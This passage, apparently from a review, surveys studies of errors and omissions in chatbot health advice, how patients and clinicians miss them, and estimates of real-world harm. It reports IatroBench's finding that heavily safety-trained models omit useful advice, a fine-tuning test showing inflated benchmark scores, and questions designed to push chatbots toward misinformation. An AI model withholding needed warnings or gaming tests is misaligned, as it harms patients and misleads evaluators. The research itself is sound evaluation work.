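In one case, the severe error was a recommendation rather than an omission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medicines, even though it also advised warning her about the high risk of a worse reaction.

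The omission figures are probably somewhat high. In the revision, language models matched each answer to the list of options, and they agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). But the automatic grader often scored an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question might not expect in the reply. Wu and colleagues describe their rates as indicators for a chosen set of cases, so they shouldn't be read as rates of harm in practice.

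### Whether missing knowledge explains the omissions

Two of NOHARM's results suggest that a lack of medical knowledge is not the main cause of these omissions. In the 2025 version, no outside benchmark, including the widely used set of medical exam questions MedQA, predicted how complete a model's plans were. In the revision, general-purpose models performed best when the prompt asked for a complete plan. Such a prompt adds no medical facts, so the models must already have been able to produce at least some of the recommendations they had left out.

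The clinical retrieval tools did better than the general-purpose models. They did well without the extra prompt, probably because their developers had already built in detailed instructions about giving medical advice. Their advantage may come from those instructions as well as from the documents they fetch, so it doesn't clearly support the missing-data explanation.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on their publicly released cases to see what cheating would look like. The model scored almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one disease could be misled in the same way by testing it on questions too similar to the training examples.

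### Why a fluent answer can hide an omission

Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false statements, which can be checked against another source. The woman with myasthenia could compare every sentence about pyridostigmine with the drug's label and find no mistake, but she wouldn't notice that the emergency warning was missing unless she already knew it.

Grading can hide an omission as well if it treats all points equally. NOHARM's revised score therefore gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. It combines precision, the weighted share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that it included:

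$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission would cause severe harm, two whose omission would cause moderate harm and four whose omission would cause mild harm. The weights add up to 44. A model that recommends everything except the most important action covers six of the seven actions, or 86%, but its weighted recall is only 20/44, or 45%. Its precision is perfect because everything it recommended was appropriate, and its overall score is 0.63.

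*IatroBench (2026)* scores harm from bad advice separately from harm from missing advice. All six models tested had a higher average harm score for missing advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for missing advice and 0.09 for bad advice, while Claude Opus averaged 0.79 and 0.16. Before the test, the researchers ranked these two as the most heavily safety-trained of the six. The results fit their prediction that such models would avoid harmful statements but leave out useful ones, although six models are too few to establish the cause. Claude Opus also did the grading, so its own low scores may be unreliable.

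Longer answers have more room for warnings but don't reliably contain them. Among the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, ChatGPT-5.5 wrote the longest answers, with a median of 182 words, and most often gave complete advice about when to seek further help. Grok 4.1 wrote the shortest, with a median of 139 words, and gave complete advice least often.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a study of visual field defects (gaps in vision) caused by brain disease. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol wrote the shortest answers and had the highest median accuracy score. Across all 150 answers, longer ones scored slightly lower for accuracy and safety. Padding may hide a warning that a patient needs. Graders can also mistake length for quality, and Li and colleagues cite research in which longer answers received higher ratings.

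Some omissions are questions the model should have asked, and OpenAI's HealthBench gives models credit for asking them. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action (2025)* explains that the benchmark's criteria cover completeness as well as accuracy, and that its context awareness category includes asking for clarification when needed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats with clinicians.

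Many grading studies allow only one message, so they can't measure what a model would do with the patient's reply. When a model asked for more information, Xiao and colleagues graded that first response as its answer. This is fair if the patient needs an ambulance, since a question could delay her, but less fair when the right advice depends on something she hasn't mentioned.

### Which questions go worst

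Xiao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions. Physicians judged 88.0% of ChatGPT's answers clinically acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini's and 74.0% of Grok's. On high-risk questions, where the patient needed emergency care, the figures fell to 78%, 68% and 58%. The models did worst on questions about acute symptoms and best on those about chronic cough and lung nodules.

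Most of the unacceptable answers contained no major factual error. Only four of ChatGPT-5.5's 18 unacceptable answers had one, as did eight of Gemini's 28 and 11 of Grok's 39. The rest failed for reasons such as omitting a warning sign or advising people to seek care too late. Medical writing often covers sudden breathlessness, so a shortage of text about it is unlikely to explain the poor results.

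Li and colleagues asked five models 30 Chinese-language questions about visual field defects on 15 August 2026, with web search turned off. Three blinded graders scored each answer from 1 to 5. Median accuracy ranged from 3.17 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 4.67 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Safety scores were mostly high, but ten of the 150 answers scored 3 or lower, including three that scored 2 or lower. None of Kimi K3's answers scored 3 or lower for safety, but with only 30 answers, its true rate of such answers could still be close to 10%.

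In the studies collected by *Large Language Models for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Chronic Liver Diseases*, ChatGPT-3.5 answered about 74% of 164 questions on cirrhosis and liver cancer correctly, and did better on general questions than on complex clinical ones. ChatGPT-4 reached about 88% accuracy and 82% completeness on 120 questions in Italian about fatty liver disease. Newer models have since replaced both.

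Models did well on questions about pectus excavatum, a chest wall deformity in which the breastbone is sunken. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, surgeons from three hospitals graded answers by ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi to 30 common questions. Every model averaged above 4.9 out of 6 for accuracy and for completeness, and Claude scored highest on both (5.39 and 5.22). Common questions are an easy test, though, because many web pages answer them directly.

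A second paper on chest wall deformities is much harder to use. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3*, Oke, Illeez and colleagues (2026) report that the models did worst on treatment questions and that 5% to 11% of answers contained hallucinations. They say they collected the answers on 16 and 17 May 2025, but their methods also describe a synthetic dataset constructed to reflect the performance ranges in earlier papers. Unless they clarify which account is right, their percentages shouldn't count as measurements.

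### Five chatbots and questions designed to mislead

One widely reported test found a much higher error rate. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), experts rated 19.6% of the 250 answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic.

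BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Like the tests that plant false claims in hospital notes, this one measures how models respond to pressure, so it can't show how often an ordinary question gets a bad answer.

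The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The training text could explain this pattern, since health agencies publish many corrections of myths about vaccines and cancer, but the test didn't examine that. Chatbots gave highly problematic answers more often to open-ended questions than to questions with a fixed right answer. Grok had the highest share of problematic answers, at 58%, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI, according to ScienceAlert. The overall difference between chatbots could have been due to chance.

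The team also asked the chatbots for scientific references. The median completeness score for these references was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate and complete list. The score doesn't measure how complete the medical answers were. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, which fits the earlier evidence that models seldom abstain.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). At the time, the service ran on a small reasoning version of GPT-5.

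They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and another that added test results or examination findings. For each of the 60 versions, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had difficulty getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. Testing each version in all 16 combinations of these factors produced 960 responses. In each response, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

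In emergencies, it chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about two patients, one having an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Emergency | Too low, symptoms only | Too low, test results included |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
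| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

So the headline rate depends heavily on one asthma case. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), the chatbot never chose too low a level in 128 responses.

In some of its wrong answers, the chatbot had identified the danger. It described the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It recognised the other patient's ketoacidosis as early or mild but still recommended care outside hospital. Adding test results made the advice worse in that case, apparently because some of them looked reassuring.

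Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too few cases at the clinical extremes. They didn't test this explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with answers that correctly identified the danger. The chatbot also gave overly urgent advice in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, so it seems to have favoured the middle of the urgency scale. Where two levels of urgency were both acceptable, its choice changed in 13.3% of responses when friends or family expressed reassurance or alarm, compared with 3.3% without such remarks.

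### What happened when the format changed

The test required the chatbot to give its triage decision as a single letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these rules mattered. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

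| Format | Acceptable urgency, all vignettes | Too low, emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The fall from 52% to 17% doesn't show that these models were safer than ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic version of each vignette, without any misleading remarks. ChatGPT Health had made an error on one of the four basic emergency vignettes, or 25%. The 17% represents eight errors in 48 responses, and all eight errors were on the asthma case without test results.

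The 50% for free answers is also hard to interpret. Every answer counted as not urgent enough advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, one level below an emergency department on the scale. In 60% of the free answers, the model recommended more urgent care depending on something it asked the patient to check or report. A single letter can't record this conditional advice, and in a one-message test the patient can't reply. Even so, a same-day appointment may be too late for someone whose breathing is failing.

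Free-text answers are sometimes scored as safer than multiple-choice ones. In another experiment, the team used its own asthma case and changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

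### Why the headline rates differ so much

The definition of an error can change the rate more than the choice of model does. This table applies five definitions to the first set of answers that Xiao and colleagues collected:

| What counts as an error | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
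| Not clinically acceptable | 12.0% | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Not clinically acceptable, high-risk questions only | 22.0% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Less than fully accurate and complete | 35.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% |

A journalist could therefore report that ChatGPT-5.5 was wrong about 3% or 35% of the time. The rate also varied with the definition in a study by Draelos and colleagues of 222 patient questions, which *No-Harm-Jury (2026)* summarises. Physicians rated 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model. Li and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study for a broader category, problematic answers, which made up 21.6% to 43.2%.

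The share of unacceptable answers also depends on the mix of questions. One-third of Xiao and colleagues' questions described emergencies, a balance they chose as a stress test. In a hypothetical mix of 90% low-risk, 8% moderate-risk and 2% high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5's share of unacceptable answers would fall from 12% to about 5%, assuming it performed as it did in each risk group. An average from a stress test therefore shouldn't be applied to everyone who uses a chatbot.

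The effect of newer models is harder to isolate because studies rarely test old and new versions the same way. In *Clinical Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.3 Responses to Patient-Oriented Questions on Scoliosis*, experts approved every answer by a standard set in advance, whereas an earlier study of ChatGPT-4.0 reported a pass rate of 78.5%. Some of that gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the studies used different questions, prompts and experts.

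Of the tests covered here, those from July and August 2026 best show how recent models write to patients, and both found some unsafe answers. The September tests of GPT-6 Sol didn't grade advice written to patients, so they don't show how often the model would leave out a warning.

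## Which errors patients and clinicians catch

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. The woman with myasthenia might ask a pharmacist about ciprofloxacin before taking it, and a doctor might correct a chatbot's draft before sending it to her. Researchers measure how often people catch such errors by giving them a model's answers, some of which are wrong, and recording what they decide.

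### Members of the public with a chatbot

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each person worked through one or two of ten invented scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

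The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Newer models have since replaced the three that were tested.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
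| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often but was better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of doing so.

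Information was lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% when a person described it. People then wrote down a relevant condition in at most 34% of all cases.

The first loss came partly from information people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those conversations, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as giving too much weight to a minor word in the message or adding wrong suggestions after a correct one. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

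The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so people hardly filtered out the wrong ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Part of this loss may just reflect people's shorter lists, because a list needed only one relevant condition to count as correct.

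Giving the models more medical knowledge would have done little for these participants, since the models already had nearly all the knowledge the task required. Bean and colleagues expect newer or specially fine-tuned models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users would do any better. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20%.

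The team also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people found hard. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss both losses.

A newer model that asked better questions might reduce the first loss, but Afrasyab's July 2026 tests suggest the problem persists. Even the best of four recent models sometimes gave confident advice when half of the patient's last message was missing.

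### Whether readers can tell a wrong answer from a right one

People can't reject a wrong answer if they can't tell it from a right one. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from a website where doctors reply and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. In three experiments, 300 people without medical expertise then evaluated some of the answers.

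In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. When they judged quality without knowing the source, they rated low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and many said they would follow the advice.

An answer counted as "low accuracy" if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so the label is loose. The doctors' replies were hasty forum posts, some full of typing errors, so people may have preferred the model's tidier writing. The model's answers averaged about 40 words, far shorter than those of current chatbots. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that readers judge medical answers partly by qualities unrelated to their accuracy.

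Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured what people did with wrong answers. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to settle with a quick search. Some saw an answer from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected that July, and others had to find the answers themselves. The researchers chose questions so that half of Copilot's answers were wrong.

| | No AI | Copilot's answer shown |
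|---|---|---|
| Copilot was right | 77.9% correct | 88.5% correct |
| Copilot was wrong | 64.7% correct | 33.0% correct |

A wrong answer from Copilot did about three times as much damage as a right answer did good. One reason may be that people who saw its answers stopped checking. An estimated 19% of them relied on their own internet search, compared with 93% of those without Copilot.

These figures imply a minimum accuracy that an assistant needs before it helps. If a share $a$ of its answers is right, each right answer raises people's accuracy by $g$, and each wrong one lowers it by $h$, the overall change is

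$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,h$$

which is above zero only when $a$ is greater than $h/(g+h)$. In this experiment, $g$ was 10.6 percentage points and $h$ was 31.7, so Copilot would have had to be right about 75% of the time. Many newer models exceed that on ordinary questions. But people who rarely meet an error may trust the assistant more, which would make $h$ larger and raise the minimum.

### Confident wording and displayed doubt

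For a third group, Kim and colleagues began some of the answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Overall accuracy was 72.8% in this group, compared with 63.9% among people who saw Copilot's usual wording. The third group also did their own searches more often when an answer began with such a phrase. Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but", had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. With either wording, people still did worse on the questions Copilot got wrong than people who had never seen its answers.

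Showing people the model's own confidence was less useful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw uncertainty scores, either for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. In all four groups, people accepted between 52% and 57% of the wrong answers, and none of the displays improved their accuracy.

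The step-by-step display discouraged checking. People who saw it opened the links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. One participant wrote that there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information.

The two results are compatible. In the first experiment, researchers wrote clear expressions of doubt into the answers. In the second, people saw GPT-4o-mini's own estimates, and Omar's tests showed that such estimates can be nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

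Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length doesn't make it more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found this in experiments, not specifically medical, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. When they adjusted the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This would work in medicine only where the model's internal confidence helps predict whether its answers are right.

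In an experiment described by PsyPost, people trusted human nurses more than AI, but their trust depended most on how intuitive the advice seemed. Describing the AI as a specialised health tool didn't make people trust it more than ChatGPT. Patients may therefore find errors hardest to catch when the advice fits what they already expect. The breathless woman with myasthenia, for example, may readily accept a routine appointment if she already thinks she is just tired.

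### Errors planted in clinicians' work

Clinicians know enough to catch many errors that patients can't, and hospitals that let a model draft replies to patients rely on them to do so. In a study by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 invented patient messages. Each message came with a drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

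According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors. Some must therefore have edited a draft without correcting its error. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Still, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

This is worrying evidence about relying on physicians' review to catch errors, but it doesn't show that the drafts made the replies worse. No group of physicians answered the same messages without drafts, so we don't know how many mistakes physicians would have made on their own.

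Training physicians to use AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

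About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would have been about 28 points if the other half were unaffected.

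All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point gap may be due to error-free recommendations helping one group rather than errors misleading the other.

Medical students may be particularly vulnerable to AI errors. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, but the correct ones didn't significantly raise it. Students who saw misleading explanations were also poorly equipped to notice the harm, because they weren't reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

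### How much of this is automation bias

Researchers often attribute these failures to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) traces the idea to aviation research. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

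A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone doesn't demonstrate the bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a test that accounts for this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with access to more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw the suggestions in some consultations, and in the others the system recorded the suggestions but didn't show them.

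When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. More than two-thirds of the agreement might therefore have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and doctors and the model tended to make the same mistake. The remaining 17 points could be automation bias, but with so few consultations they could also be chance.

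Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment with mammograms, which *Augmentation or erosion* calls the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they got more than half wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were single ratings on a scale, however, and a doctor may weigh a written argument differently.

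The most informative test has doctors commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system running on Llama 4 Scout, along with the sources it cited. They could then change their own answer. Two rates describe how well they used the advice:

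$$\text{adoption} = \frac{\text{switched to the correct advice}}{\text{wrong at first, advice right}} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%$$

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{kept their correct answer}}{\text{right at first, advice wrong}} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

Ideally, both rates would be 100%. A doctor who accepted all advice would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. These physicians were clearly more selective, but they still replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in about a third of the cases where that could happen.

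Whether physicians gave in to CORA's wrong answer was closely related to how they judged its citations. When no cited source seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. A citation that appears to support a wrong answer may therefore make the error harder to catch. This matters because an important argument for retrieval is that clinicians can check the source.

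The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomize which citations looked convincing. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support in the source, in which case the citation wasn't what changed their minds.

These experiments support a moderate version of automation bias. Wrong advice sways people who see it, by an amount that varies a great deal, but clinicians still reject much of it. Explanations don't reliably protect people from its influence. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

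### When assistance improves decisions

The opposite failure, ignoring good advice, is also common. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work on up to six invented cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. If automation bias had been the main problem in this trial, the physicians using GPT-4 would have scored much closer to the model.

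Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* reports that in a second trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians consulted an AI either first or for a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone.

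The studies that found overreliance also found benefits. With CORA, the dermatology physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing its answers, they corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. The Spanish doctors included the right diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. That comparison favours the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

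How often a model is wrong has a large effect on whether it corrects more diagnoses than it makes wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists used an image model that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. With assistance, a wrong diagnosis became right in 477 readings, and a right one became wrong in 32. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. The model classifies tissue images and doesn't write advice, so its low error rate is weak evidence about chatbots. But the trial shows that harmful changes can be few when a model's errors are rare, even if people miss some of those errors.

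### What simulated tasks cannot show

Most of these experiments included far more errors than people would probably see in ordinary use. Half of the answers were wrong in the two experiments with yes-or-no questions, as were half of the recommendations given to one group in Pakistan. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but this means the overall loss of accuracy can't be used to estimate the loss in a clinic.

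It is hard to predict whether a study will overestimate or underestimate the share of errors people catch in practice. Participants who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and check more, so people could miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Physicians in a study may also suspect that errors were planted. But a physician answering invented messages knows that no patient will be harmed and may read them less carefully.

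In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Ethan Goh, who led the GPT-4 trial on diagnosis, points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Someone in pain can describe how it feels and notice when it gets worse, whereas participants in the Oxford study had only a written description. But a frightened patient may also leave out more or accept the most reassuring suggestion. The Oxford scenarios covered common conditions, so they are a poor guide to how people with rare diseases would do. Some of those patients know their disease well, and a woman who has had myasthenia for ten years might spot the ciprofloxacin error at once.

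Whether patients and clinicians catch omissions is largely untested. The yes-or-no questions and the CORA experiment measured whether people accept a wrong answer, not whether they notice a missing warning.

A doctor can check the patient's record, call the patient or ask a colleague, but may have dozens of other messages waiting. Doctors can also ignore the model, and often seem to. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), clinicians at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable sign that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes.

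## How often errors reach patients in practice

An error in a model's answer harms someone only if several things happen in turn. Someone asks a health question, the answer contains a serious error, the person acts on it, and the action does damage. The expected number of people harmed is therefore

$$H = N \times e \times a \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of health questions, $e$ the share answered with a serious error, $a$ the share of those errors that someone acts on, and $h$ the share of those actions that cause harm.

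Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a million questions and 5% of the answers contain a serious error. That makes 50,000 bad answers. If people act on 20% of them and 1% of those actions cause harm, 100 people are harmed.

The uncertainties in the three shares multiply together. If each share could be three times as high or a third as high, the total could be anywhere from about 4 to 2,700. The shares must also describe the same questions and the same people. For example, ChatGPT Health's 52% failure rate in emergencies came from a handful of vignettes, so multiplying it by the number of people in a poll would give a meaningless total.

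Surveys show roughly how many people ask, and graders have estimated $e$ many times. Few studies have measured $a$ with real patients, and $h$ is the least known.

### How many people ask, and how many stop there

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) gives another OpenAI figure, about 40 million people a day, and says they are all US adults. That would be roughly 15% of US adults every day, which is hard to reconcile with independent surveys.

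The health research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March, then polled 2,480 in May (KFF, 2026). Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* is based on a June survey of 3,488 adults.

| Survey | What it counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
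| KFF, May 2026 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The monthly figure was 17% in June 2024, so use has grown quickly. Estimates also depend on how the survey question is worded. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes an earlier Pew survey in which only about two in ten said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

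Of the people who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF they followed up with a doctor or other health professional. The other 42% make up about 12% of all US adults. Among adults under 30, 21% had used AI for physical health and not followed up.

Most of these people may not have needed a doctor. Some wanted general information, and others had already seen a doctor; 22% of adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. The greater concern is the 15% who use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. If the chatbot wrongly tells them to wait, they may never see a clinician who could correct the error. Cost makes this more likely for some people. About one in five AI health users told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to AI.

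### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Most error rates come from questions that researchers wrote or selected. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health, or about 12 per user.

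Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-rated reply, and a score of 3 or lower counted as high-risk. About 22% of the health conversations were high-risk, ranging from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information.

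Because one bad reply marks a whole conversation, 22% is not the share of answers that were unsafe. If each reply independently had a 2% chance of a high-risk score, a conversation with ten replies would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of containing at least one.

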